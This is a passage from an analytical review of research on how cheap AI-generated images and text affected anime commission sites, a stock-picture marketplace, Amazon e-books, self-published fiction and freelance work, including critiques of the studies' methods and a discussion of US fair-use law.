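|---|---|---|---|
| All posted orders | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Personal use only | −63% | +1,816% | +613% |
| Commercial use allowed | −9% | +48% | +34% |
| Completed orders | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Completed by artists who joined before the leak | −40% | +222% | +93% |

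In money, the extra revenue came to 56,674 yuan a week, or about $8,100, so this was a large change in a small market.

### Many new cheap orders

Most of the growth came from people who wanted a picture for themselves. Personal orders rose by about 130 a week and commercial orders by 37. Zhang and colleagues suggest that individuals had already wanted such pictures but could not afford them, while companies needed better quality than the model could provide and worried about copyright.

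New buyers of this kind can pull down the average price even if nobody pays less than before. Suppose a market has 100 commercial orders a week at 1,000 yuan each, and 235 newcomers then order simpler pictures at 323 yuan each. Orders would rise by 235%, revenue would rise by 76% and the average price would fall by 47%, as in the study. The paper's conclusion that consumers could now get their orders done 64% more cheaply is therefore too strong, even apart from the arithmetic. Prices for personal orders fell sharply, but those orders may also have become simpler.

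The paper describes commercial orders as relatively stable, although its regression estimates that they rose by 48%. The regression measures changes relative to wallpaper orders, so both can be true if wallpaper orders fell by about a third. In that case, the actual number of tachie orders would have grown by roughly 127%, compared with 235% relative to wallpapers. If the fall in wallpaper orders was seasonal and would have reduced tachie orders too, 235% is still the right estimate of the leak's effect, but it is too high if AI caused the fall.

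### Weak points in the comparison

AI could well have affected wallpaper orders. Stable Diffusion had been free to download for six weeks before the leak, and it was not limited to anime. The paper's example of an order is a wallpaper for the background of a "VTuber" stream, in which the presenter appears as an animated character, so some buyers probably used both categories. With free image generators, these buyers might have made their own wallpapers or spent their money on character drawings instead. Either change would make the study overstate the growth in tachie orders. If AI increased demand for wallpapers as well, the study would understate that growth.

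The main comparison also uses only about 8% of the 197,068 orders. Its two categories averaged 124 orders a week over 126 weekly observations, or about 15,600 orders. The paper reports its main results as significant at the 1% level, with standard errors of around 0.000000000000002, which is impossibly precise for a market study. The software estimated uncertainty from variation between categories. With only one affected and one unaffected category, the equation fits that variation perfectly, so the calculated error is almost zero and the true margin of error is unknown.

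Another problem is that the prices are buyers' budgets. Zhang and colleagues used the lower end of each buyer's range, which averaged 844 yuan, while the upper end averaged 2,238. If buyers started posting wider ranges after the leak, the recorded price would have fallen even if artists earned the same. Only about a third of posted orders were completed, so the posted totals overstate artists' income. The results for completed orders are more relevant to artists and somewhat better, with revenue nearly doubling.

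The jump in personal orders is so large that the leak may not be the only cause. Orders rose by 130 a week to 19 times their earlier level, which implies that they started at only about seven a week. A change in how the site sorted orders or guided buyers could have produced part of the increase. According to a student essay, *Personal artwork commissioning market* (2024), artists on Mihuashi can also list their prices in a "display window" and sell places in their queue. Zhang and colleagues describe only orders that buyers posted. If buyers moved from one channel to the other, posted orders would change even if total demand did not. There is no direct evidence that either change happened in October 2022, but a comparison of two categories cannot rule them out.

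### Whether artists were better off

Artists who had joined Mihuashi before October 2022 completed 97% of the orders after the leak and received 98% of the revenue. The paper concludes from this that newcomers with AI tools did not displace human artists. That was true as of February 2023, but the newcomers had been on the site for less than five months, and buyers tend to choose artists with a record of finished work. The paper does not give the share that new artists would win in an ordinary five months. Artists who had joined earlier could also have used the leaked model, and the data do not show which of them did.

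Completed orders rose to 3.2 times their earlier number and revenue from them doubled, so the average commission paid 39% less. To earn the same per hour, an artist would have had to finish each commission in about 61% of the time it took before. The study has no data on working hours and does not report revenue per artist, so the group's higher revenue does not show that each artist was better paid.

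Zhang and colleagues advise artists to adopt AI because it could make them faster. Using AI might explain how artists could afford to accept cheaper orders, but evidence from Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing anime art, gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that fewer than 0.5% of established creators on Pixiv switched to posting mainly AI images after NovelAI's launch. They could not see whether artists used AI for sketches or other parts of a picture, so more of them may have used it without saying so.

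### The same model on Pixiv

Kim and colleagues studied the same event with much more data, about 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023. They compared illustrators with comic artists because comics must show the same character consistently across panels, which NovelAI's model did badly. In November 2022, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. The leak came three days after the launch, so monthly data cannot separate the effect of the free copy from that of the paid service.

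Established illustrators posted 10.1% less after the launch, relative to comic artists. Those who mostly used their posts to advertise something for sale, such as subscriptions or books, posted 14.3% less. Illustrations also received about 30% fewer new bookmarks, a sign that viewers paid less attention to each one. Bookmarks fell more for pictures based on games and series that attracted more AI images. But the least active half of illustrators posted 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them.

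These results are less encouraging than those from Mihuashi, but they measure something different. Pictures on Pixiv are free to post and compete with each other for attention. People who joined after the launch made nearly 90% of the AI images, and those who mainly used AI posted about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as an established illustrator. On Mihuashi, a buyer hires one person to draw a particular character, so a large supply of other pictures does less harm. But many illustrators use Pixiv to find paying subscribers and clients, so losing attention there could reduce their income later, though Kim and colleagues did not measure income.

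An earlier study of Pixiv, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), found milder changes. About 4% fewer new human creators joined in early 2023 than in early 2022, and creators with accounts at least five years old stayed as active as before. The study had no comparison group for these figures, so something other than AI may have caused the decline.

### After February 2023

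No published study seems to track Mihuashi's prices and orders beyond February 2023, so whether the growth lasted is unknown. Later evidence comes mostly from interviews and news reports and is less encouraging.

Some commercial work did disappear. Cheung, in *Is the panic over AI art overblown?*, describes a Chinese illustrator, Zhang Wei, whom a company hired to draw 65 characters for novels at 120 yuan each. The company liked the first draft and paid for it, then replaced him with an AI tool a few days later. This is only one case, but it shows that an artist can lose work even while orders increase across the market. Slashdot's *Graphics Artists In China Push Back On AI and Its Averaging Effect* summarises a 2025 report in The Verge that image generators had changed what Chinese clients thought graphic art should cost and how long it should take. Freelancers in advertising were particularly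 at risk.

Illustrators elsewhere had similar complaints. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide that found declining income growth, and Creative Boom's *No, you're not imagining it* (2025) describes established professionals whose commissions had dried up. Neither separates the effect of AI from that of a weak economy or smaller client budgets.

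People in China were still paying for hand-drawn anime characters in 2026, but they had become suspicious of the artists. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 members of the community that uses Mihuashi and similar sites. The community strongly discourages AI and expects artists to oppose it publicly. Buyers who suspect an artist of secretly using it may demand an *AI duidu*, a bet in which the artist has to draw live on video. The accuser usually chooses the subject and often reveals it only after the stream has begun. Experienced artists and buyers then vote on whether AI made the disputed picture. Each side typically stakes two to three times the price of the commission. In one case, 252 of 287 voters decided against the artist.

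The test works poorly on skilled artists, who can draw the picture by hand even if they didn't the first time. The distrust also burdens innocent artists, who have to keep sketches and recordings as proof. Shen and colleagues mostly interviewed accusers and the people who held the stakes, and only three accused artists, so their account may understate this harm.

This distrust makes the advice to adopt AI look risky for this market, since an artist who follows it openly may lose customers. But artists who draw everything by hand may also struggle to charge more for it, because buyers who want human work can't reliably recognise it and have little reason to pay extra based only on an artist's word. Shen and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of people would not pay as much for AI art as for human work, and an experiment in which people told real and AI images apart only 62% of the time.

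## AI images in a stock-picture marketplace

Stock-picture sites sell the right to use finished pictures, whereas buyers on Mihuashi commission new ones from an artist they choose. A journalist writing about petrol prices, for example, might search a stock-picture site for a picture of a woman filling up her car and pay to use one of the results. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied what happened when one of the largest of these sites, which they do not name, began to accept AI images.

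### How the site works

Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, all at the same price. The artist gets 33% of that price, so if a $30 plan includes ten pictures, each use earns the artist about $1. Artists bear the cost of making a picture before they know whether anyone wants it, and 73% of the pictures in the study had never sold.

In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the rule took effect six months later. Sellers must label any picture made wholly or partly with AI. Mainly because of copyright worries, the site bars AI from editorial pictures, which show real brands or illustrate the news. AI images could therefore enter the market for pictures of tennis balls but not for pictures of Starbucks.

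Goldberg and Lam treat each search keyword as a market. They collected about 3.3 million pictures by 62,000 artists under 1,841 keywords, 395 of which are brands. They then used difference-in-differences to compare ordinary keywords with brand keywords. They have enough markets to calculate a believable margin of error, unlike the Mihuashi study, which has only two categories.

Brands are still an imperfect comparison. Before the announcement, 82% of new brand pictures sold, compared with 24% of the others, though the two groups had followed similar trends. The labels may also be unreliable, although sellers who hide their use of AI risk losing their accounts. If some hid it anyway, the study counts their pictures as human-made and understates the loss to human artists.

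### When more pictures mean fewer sales

Cheap production brings in more sellers and gives buyers more choice, but buyers have to search through whatever the sellers upload. Goldberg and Lam's model has both effects. Let M be the share of potential sellers who offer a picture, and q the chance that a buyer who looks at a random picture likes it enough to use it. The share of buyers who bother to search is q + βM, where β is the value they put on a large choice. With I potential buyers,

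sales = I × (q + βM) × q.

With 1,000 buyers and the values from the paper's simulation (q = 0.25 and β = 1), the site sells about 113 pictures if a fifth of potential sellers take part. If that share doubles and the new pictures are as good as the old ones, sales rise by 44%, but each picture's chance of selling falls by 28%. If the new pictures are instead so poor that q drops to 0.15, total sales fall by 27%, because buyers give up on a site full of pictures they don't want. Economists call this congestion. Zhang and Zhang (2026) build a larger model of the same problem, which they describe as information pollution, in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*.

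### What changed after the rule

The latest estimates come from the abstract of a May 2026 talk at Northwestern University (Goldberg 2026, in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*). The table compares them with those from the 2025 version. All estimates are changes relative to the brand keywords.

| | May 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
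| New human-made pictures | −20% | −15% |
| Artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made pictures | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's coefficients into percentages. The paper's introduction presents the log coefficients themselves as percentages, 78% for pictures and 39% for sales, the same mistake as in the Mihuashi study. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), written for Stanford's business school, repeats both figures. The abstract of the talk does not explain why the estimates changed. Each keyword counts equally in the 2025 regressions, so the column's percentages describe a typical market, not the site's totals.

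The growth in total sales is the least certain result, and much less well established than the losses to human sellers. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they assumed that each sale happened in the month of upload. When they spread the sales over later months, the 2025 estimate of total growth dropped from 48% to 13%, while the estimated fall in sales of human-made pictures changed only from 32% to 34%.

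In the 2026 estimates, human-made sales and the number of artists making them fell by about the same percentage, so the artists who stayed sold roughly as many pictures each as before. They uploaded about 20% more each to do so (0.85 ÷ 0.71 = 1.20). Even this may make their position look better than it was, since the artists who stayed were probably the better sellers to begin with. The others may not all have left the marketplace, because artists who switch entirely to AI also drop out of the count.

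Much of the decline among human artists began before AI images could compete on the site, so that competition cannot have directly caused this part of it. In the six months between the announcement and the rule taking effect, uploads of human-made pictures fell by 14% and the number of artists making them fell by 16%. Goldberg and Lam suggest that artists disliked the policy. They found complaints about unfair competition on the site's forums, but no posts about quitting. Some artists may also have been preparing to switch.

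Buyers may also have started making their own pictures with AI. Since they could do this more safely for tennis balls than for Starbucks, the method would count the lost sales as an effect of the site's rule. Goldberg and Lam think this mattered little, because buyers come to the site for pictures with clear rights. *Adobe's AI Tool Is Destroying Its Own Stock Photo Business* (Schonauer, 2026) relays a claim that Adobe's image generator, Firefly, is taking customers from the company's picture library. This second-hand report covers only one company, but it suggests that the problem may have grown since the study's data ended.

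### Better pictures, or more of the same?

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a program on pictures from before the rule to predict which ones would sell. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, it scores the one that sold higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the 2026 measure, quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% among human-made pictures. Goldberg infers that weaker artists left. But the program gives higher scores to pictures that resemble earlier successes, and it may miss faults that older pictures never had, such as a hand with six fingers.

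For variety, they used a Google model that turns each picture into a list of more than a thousand numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. Goldberg and Lam averaged the embeddings of each market's older pictures and measured how far new ones lay from that average. In the 2025 version, new pictures had moved slightly away from it and were about 6% more spread out in their distance from it, so the paper concluded that AI had added variety.

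The 2026 abstract is less positive, reporting that AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value, and that human artists have moved into niches. The two results are compatible, because a thousand near-copies that are all far from the old average would raise the 2025 measure but give a buyer little more than one of them would.

### Which markets lost most

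The 2025 paper splits the keywords by whether they mainly return pictures of people and by whether they had more or fewer than 374 pictures before the rule.

| Type of market | All new pictures | Human-made pictures | Artists not using AI | Human-made sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +145% | −17% | −20% | −32% |
| Other subjects | +87% | −23% | −24% | −31% |
| Smaller | +163% | −13% | −18% | −23% |
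| Larger | +85% | −25% | −25% | −38% |

Pictures of people need signed consent from anyone recognisable. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this requirement protects photographers who work with real models, since an AI figure may resemble someone who never agreed. The requirement seems to have kept more artists working, but it did not protect their sales.

The paper warns that small niche markets are particularly at risk. These markets attracted the most AI images relative to their size, and a new human-made picture's chance of selling fell by 7 percentage points there, compared with 4 in larger markets. On the other measures, however, human artists lost more in the larger markets. Those losses would be one reason for human artists to move into niches, as the 2026 abstract reports they are now doing.

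### Free weights or cheap subscriptions?

This case is better evidence about cheap image generation than about open models. Goldberg and Lam know whether AI made a picture but not which model did. The tools they mention, DALL-E, Midjourney and Firefly, are all closed, and the site also offered its own generator. Sellers could use an open model such as Stable Diffusion, but they did not need one to make AI images.

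In anime art, by contrast, free weights clearly mattered. Kim and colleagues counted about 360,000 Pixiv posts tagged with NovelAI, which built its model on Stable Diffusion, compared with 11,600 for Midjourney and 10,600 for DALL-E. A seller of ordinary stock pictures had less need for a specialised model.

The sums are also small. Ten sales a month at $1 each would pay for a $10 subscription like NovelAI's cheapest. Free weights save a seller that $10 but require a suitable graphics card. Large numbers of AI images would probably have reached the site even if every good generator had been closed, as long as competition kept subscriptions cheap. Open models may have helped keep them cheap, but nobody has tested this on the site's data, such as by checking whether uploads jumped after major open releases.

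### Why human sellers lost here

Orders on Mihuashi grew after the NovelAI leak, and pricing explains much of the difference between the two markets. Prices on Mihuashi could fall, which let in new buyers. The stock site's price stayed fixed, so cheaper production led to more pictures instead of lower prices. Photographers could neither undercut the newcomers nor charge more for better work. Goldberg and Lam doubt that free pricing would have helped, because cheaper AI images would be a better bargain for buyers and more expensive ones would attract even more sellers.

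Stock pictures are also easier to replace than commissioned pictures of a particular character, because a buyer who needs a picture of a tennis ball can use any decent one. Entry is easier too, since a newcomer to the stock site can upload hundreds of pictures and wait for buyers to find them through search, while a newcomer to Mihuashi has to persuade a buyer to choose them before earning anything.

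Cheap entry alone is not enough to crowd people out. CGTrader sells 3D models that game designers and architects build into their own work. Fortune (2026) reports that AI-made models were one in six uploads there but only 2.6% of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue in the year to May 2026. Those shares imply that the average AI-made model sold for less than half the overall average price. Buyers evidently did not regard AI-made models as good substitutes for human-made ones.

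In surveys by the stock site Storyblocks, about two-thirds of stock buyers also said human-made content was better, according to Digital Camera World's *Two-thirds of content buyers believe human-made is better than GenAI*. But 87% had used AI content in the past year. Their use of AI content is better evidence than their stated preference, especially since Storyblocks does not accept AI uploads and so benefits from the first result.

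### Jobs and earnings

If AI images are taking sales from artists, the damage hardly appears in national employment figures so far. Christos Makridis's 2026 study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* compares American artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. On this measure of exposure, composers score about 0.7, animators 0.54 and dancers 0.04, according to Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields*. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings in the more exposed occupations kept pace with the rest. Some exposed occupations added jobs more slowly in 2023, but the differences were modest.

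Hours rose more clearly. Semafor's *AI is not replacing artists but is changing how they work* takes this as a sign that AI was not reducing artists' workload. But longer hours at the same annual earnings mean lower hourly pay, so the increase is not obviously good news.

These findings conflict less with the stock site's results than they appear to. The exposure scores are based on what language models can do, so they don't reliably show which artists compete with image generators. The broad occupational categories also combine staff designers with people who sell pictures online, and the earnings average leaves out anyone who quits art. One group of freelancers could easily lose a quarter of its sales without the drop showing up in these data.

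Artists report more harm. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 verified professionals for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), and respondents overwhelmingly described fewer job opportunities and more stress. Most were strongly opposed to using AI, though some faced pressure from clients and employers to use it. In Britain, nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of AI, according to a report by creators' organisations (described in The Independent, *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*). Posts for image-creation jobs on freelance sites also fell by 17% (*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, 2025).

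Such surveys need care, as the British photographers' figures show. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that only 600 of about 3,000 members of the Association of Photographers replied, and that their income had risen by 10% in a year. It gives their total loss as £1,012 million, then converts this to $1.4 million. At the stated loss of £34,900 per person, the first sum would be the losses of 29,000 photographers and the second those of about 29. Many photographers have probably lost some work to AI, but we can't tell from this survey how much.

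### Market harm in US copyright law

Developers train image models on pictures that mostly belong to other people. American law allows unlicensed copying if it is fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original work. An AI picture of a tennis ball may take sales from photographs of tennis balls even if it doesn't copy any particular one. Lawyers call this market dilution, and they disagree about whether it counts as harm under the fourth factor.

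In *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria treated such indirect competition as potentially "highly relevant", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta won because the authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of such competition. Publishers Weekly quotes the judge as saying that plaintiffs will often win with "better-developed records on the market effects". The stock-picture study provides the kind of evidence he found missing, but for images, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) makes a similar case for books.

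A plaintiff would still have trouble using the study. It measures the combined effect of all image generators, while a plaintiff has to show the harm done by one company's copying. A model trained only on licensed pictures might also have crowded out the same sellers, in which case the harm came from competition, not unlicensed training. Some findings help the developers, since buyers got more choice and the 2025 version found that AI images differed from existing ones. Goldberg and Lam think their results may support some payment to the owners of training pictures, but they do not calculate whether society gained or lost overall.

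The US government rejects the dilution theory. In a brief supporting OpenAI on 1 September 2026, it called the theory "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026). It argued that courts should judge training separately from what a model later produces, and that copyright law does not guard against competition from a new work in the same genre. The brief is only advisory. Four weeks later, a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, and found market harm. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the ruling does not settle the question for generative models, because the tool only retrieved existing text. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) found no settled answer in early November.

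The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson and her co-authors argued in *Science* in October that claims of dilution need evidence about particular AI systems and markets, according to Infobae's *Expertos debaten si la IA generativa debilita los incentivos para crear obras* (2026). On that view, a result for stock pictures is weak evidence about novels or commissioned portraits. They want legislatures rather than courts to respond to any proven harm, for example with licensing schemes, and they warn that rulings against fair use would increase the legal risk for open-source models too.

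Licence fees could matter more to open developers than the price of chips. Sehwag and colleagues trained a model for $1,890 on 37 million pictures, some of them AI-made. A fee of one cent per picture would have added $370,000, almost 200 times the cost of the training run. Better chips or algorithms would lower this added cost only if they also reduced the number of pictures needed for training.

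## Cheap text in book publishing and freelance work

Cheap images increased orders for commissioned anime art but reduced sales for human sellers of stock pictures. Text markets have a similar divide. The author of a self-published book, like the seller of a stock picture, does the work before anyone has agreed to buy it, while a freelance writer usually works to a client's order. Many new books appeared once text became cheap to generate, as the image markets would suggest, but orders for freelance writing fell. If freelance writing had followed commissioned art, writers would have received many new orders at lower prices.

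### Three times as many books

The broadest evidence on books comes from Amazon, which sells over two-thirds of the world's e-books and lets anyone publish one. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, report that monthly releases there rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text.

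Growth varied by subject. An earlier version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, compares each category's busiest month in 2025 with its busiest in 2022. Travel books grew ninefold and sports books nearly sevenfold, but literature and fiction grew only 1.3-fold. American copyright registrations showed no such surge, since self-publishing authors often don't register their books.

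Amazon doesn't publish sales for each title, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings to measure how much people used a book. In a separate set of e-books with known sales, ratings and sales were closely related. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the researchers projected every book's total to six years after release. To do this, they recorded the totals for about 331,000 titles on 6 February and 5 April 2026 and measured how fast books of each age were gaining ratings. The projection is least reliable for the newest books. If AI books lose their readers faster than older books did, the projection overstates how popular they will be.

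To find AI text, the researchers ran about the first 1,000 words of 48,193 books through a detector made by Pangram Labs and counted a book as AI if the detector found any. The opening can misrepresent the rest of a book, because an author may use AI only for the introduction or only for later chapters. Two checks suggest that the overall share is about right. The detector found almost no AI text in books from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detected share also roughly matches the 63% one would get by assuming that AI accounts for all growth since 2022, from roughly 110,000 releases a month to 300,000.

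AI books attracted 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, and their star ratings were about 0.2 lower. Average use of new books therefore fell, but the number of modestly used books rose. For example, suppose 20 of the 100 books released in a category each month used to find a modest readership. If releases triple to 300 and only 10% find one, the average book does worse, but 30 books find a modest readership instead of 20. However, Reimers and Waldfogel found no clear improvement among the 200 most-used books in each category and month.

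Much of the gap comes from which authors use AI. More than 40% of books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by established authors, and less successful established authors used it more. In comparisons of books by the same author, a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap has narrowed since 2023, apparently because the models improved.

Established authors kept publishing, unlike the human sellers who pulled back on the stock-picture site. Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books published in eight small categories since 2008. Authors who had started before ChatGPT released more books from 2024 onwards, after adjusting for how output usually changes over a career. The latest version of the paper adds that these authors' output of books without AI content stayed stable, so the extra books must contain some. These findings don't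 cover the authors' income.

### Why the estimated gain to readers shrank

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. The study's estimate of how much AI added to it changed considerably between versions.

| Version | Comparison | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books like those before and after language models, in the long run | 25–50% |
| Summary, May 2026 | Releases in 2020–2022 and in 2023–2025 | about 5%, or 10% at the peak release rate |
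| Revision, May 2026 | All 2025 releases and only those without AI | 7.2% |
| Latest revision | AI books' contribution | "only modestly" higher |

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel had not yet used a detector. They compared the whole supply of books before and after language models spread, and attributed every change between the two periods to AI. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) describes the same kind of comparison but gives a far smaller gain, without explaining the drop from January's figure. Readers would have lost 13% if average quality had fallen as it did but the number of books had not grown, so the result depends heavily on quantity.

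The May revision asks a narrower question, which is what readers would lose if the AI books disappeared from one year's releases. Surplus in its model is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)],

where δ is the average value readers put on a book, Σ adds up all the new books, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how readily readers accept one new book in place of another. New releases are a small part of the assumed market, so the gain from AI books is approximately

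(1 − a)^(−(1−σ)) − 1,

where a is the AI books' share of all use of new releases. The researchers take σ to be 0.443. A gain of 7.2% then implies that a is about 12%, so AI books made up more than half of the titles in 2025 but only about an eighth of the use. If σ is 0.75, the gain falls to 3.2%, because most readers of the AI books would have been nearly as happy with something else.

This gain applies to one year's new books, and people also read older ones. In the formula, an additional book can never make a reader worse off. The formula also leaves out the time people spend searching through bad books, and search time is what drove buyers away in the model of the stock-picture site. The true benefit could therefore be smaller than 7%, and the latest version's vaguer wording is easier to defend.

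### Sales and revenue in self-published fiction

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* uses actual sales and complete texts, but for a narrower group of books. It covers 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher supplied daily Amazon sales up to June 2026, and the researchers ran every chapter through Pangram's detector.

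| Text the detector flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The middle group probably includes some books that people wrote without AI. The detector's reported false-alarm rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied to each passage, a human-written novel cut into 300 passages would have an 11% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Such errors are very unlikely to put a book in the last group, so the results for that group are more reliable.

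Over the whole period, books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. A few sold very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies within a year, before Amazon took its share. Books with substantial AI text also reuse unusual phrases from earlier books more often. These phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 best-selling AI titles, compared with 38% in the 50 best-selling titles without AI.

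The study's main result is that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by 54%. The design exaggerates this fall because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Every title was new in the first quarter, but by 2026 most were past their first months, when books usually sell best. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold.

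Comparing each book's sales up to 90 days after release avoids this problem. On that measure, revenue per selling book rose in 2024, then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. Among books without AI text, revenue per selling book fell in every genre group except fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and it rose by 35%. This is consistent with AI books taking sales from the others, but with only eight genre groups, a change in readers' tastes could also explain it.

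Human-written books also had a smaller lead in genres where more titles are in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Like the stock-picture site, Kindle Unlimited charges a fixed fee, so human authors cannot win readers back by lowering their prices.

These results are compatible with the steady output that Reimers and Waldfogel found, since authors can keep writing while earning less per book. If earnings stay low, some may eventually stop.

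### Freelance posts in 2022 and 2023

The best-known study of freelance work is *Who is AI replacing?* by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), which appeared online in January 2025 and in the October issue of *Management Science*. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, it covers 1.4 million job posts on one large platform from July 2021 to July 2023, so it describes the effect of the earliest versions of ChatGPT.

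The researchers again used difference-in-differences, comparing posts for work that AI could plausibly do, such as writing and programming, with posts for what they call manual-intensive work, such as video editing. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work that AI could plausibly do had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. For images, they measured the change after image generators became available in 2022.

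| Type of work | Change in posts relative to manual-intensive work |
|---|---|
| Writing | −30% |
| Software and web development | −21% |
| Engineering | −10% |
| Graphic design and 3D modelling | −17% |

As on Mihuashi, these changes are relative, here to posts for video editing and similar work. If those posts had grown by 10%, a 30% relative decline would mean that writing posts fell by 23%. Some clients may also have moved their budgets from articles to videos, which would make the gap larger than the loss to writers.

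Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and better paid on average. Skills per post rose by 2%, clients' budgets by 6% and applications per post by 9%. The average budget could have risen without any particular job paying more. If the fifth of posts that disappeared had budgets about 21% below average, their disappearance alone would raise the average by 6%. Freelancers who used to do the simple jobs gained nothing from the higher average, and they faced more competition for the remaining jobs.

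Other measures from the same period show smaller losses. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a study in which freelancers in writing-related services got 2% fewer jobs per month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release. That study followed individual workers, while Demirci and colleagues counted clients' job posts, many of which may never lead to a hire.

### What happened to freelancers afterwards

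Demand for writing did not recover. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares posts on the freelance site Upwork with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, posts for content writing (such as blog posts and product descriptions) fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. The table shows each kind of work's share of ChatGPT use and of Upwork posts, and how the Upwork share changed in the year to the first half of 2026.

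| Type of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts | Change in Upwork share, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.4% | −0.10 |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.1% | −0.14 |
| Graphic and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | −0.14 |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 |

Content writing lost almost a third of its share of posts in that year, art and illustration about a ninth, and graphic design hardly any. People seem to write for themselves with ChatGPT but still hire someone for a finished design or video. Only 43 of 63 kinds of work fitted the pattern of heavy ChatGPT use with a falling share of posts or light use with a rising one. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the conclusion that freelancers still have a role, but the figures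 for writing are credible because they go against that interest.

Complex work may pay more per project without paying much more per hour. AI-related projects on Upwork had fixed budgets 52% higher than comparable projects, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, so most of the extra money probably paid for more work.

Clients have also begun to give less weight to freelancers' backgrounds and slightly more to price. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examined 2.26 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang trained a program to predict how many contracts each worker would win, then measured how much the prediction relied on price and how much on education, experience and reviews. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the importance of the worker's background fell by 7.8% and that of price rose by 1.1%, while demand moved towards cheaper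 workers. The changes are small but were still growing when the data ended. The data show most of each profile only as it stood in March 2026 and exclude workers who had closed their accounts.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) finds a similar pattern in company spending, using payment records from the expense-management company Ramp. Freelance sites' share of firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share rose from zero to 2.85%. The study includes only firms that were using freelance sites in early 2022, some of which would have stopped using them anyway. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar cut from freelance sites was accompanied by only three cents of extra spending on the two AI companies. Among the next most reliant firms it was 30 cents, so the saving is uncertain. Neither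 figure counts the time employees spend doing the work with AI.

### Images and text compared

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Many new sellers of stock pictures, few new artists completing orders on Mihuashi | Many new authors, more applicants for each freelance job |
| Price | Lower for commissions, fixed for stock pictures | Lower for AI books, higher average budgets for the remaining freelance jobs |
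| Volume | More stock pictures and anime commissions, fewer freelance design posts | More books, fewer freelance writing posts |
| Quality | Slightly higher on the stock site's predictive measure | Lower average use of new books, more modestly used ones |
| Who lost | Human sellers of stock pictures, some illustrators | Freelance writers, probably some self-published novelists |
| Judging before purchase | Easy, since the buyer can see a finished picture | Hard for a book, easy for a short article |

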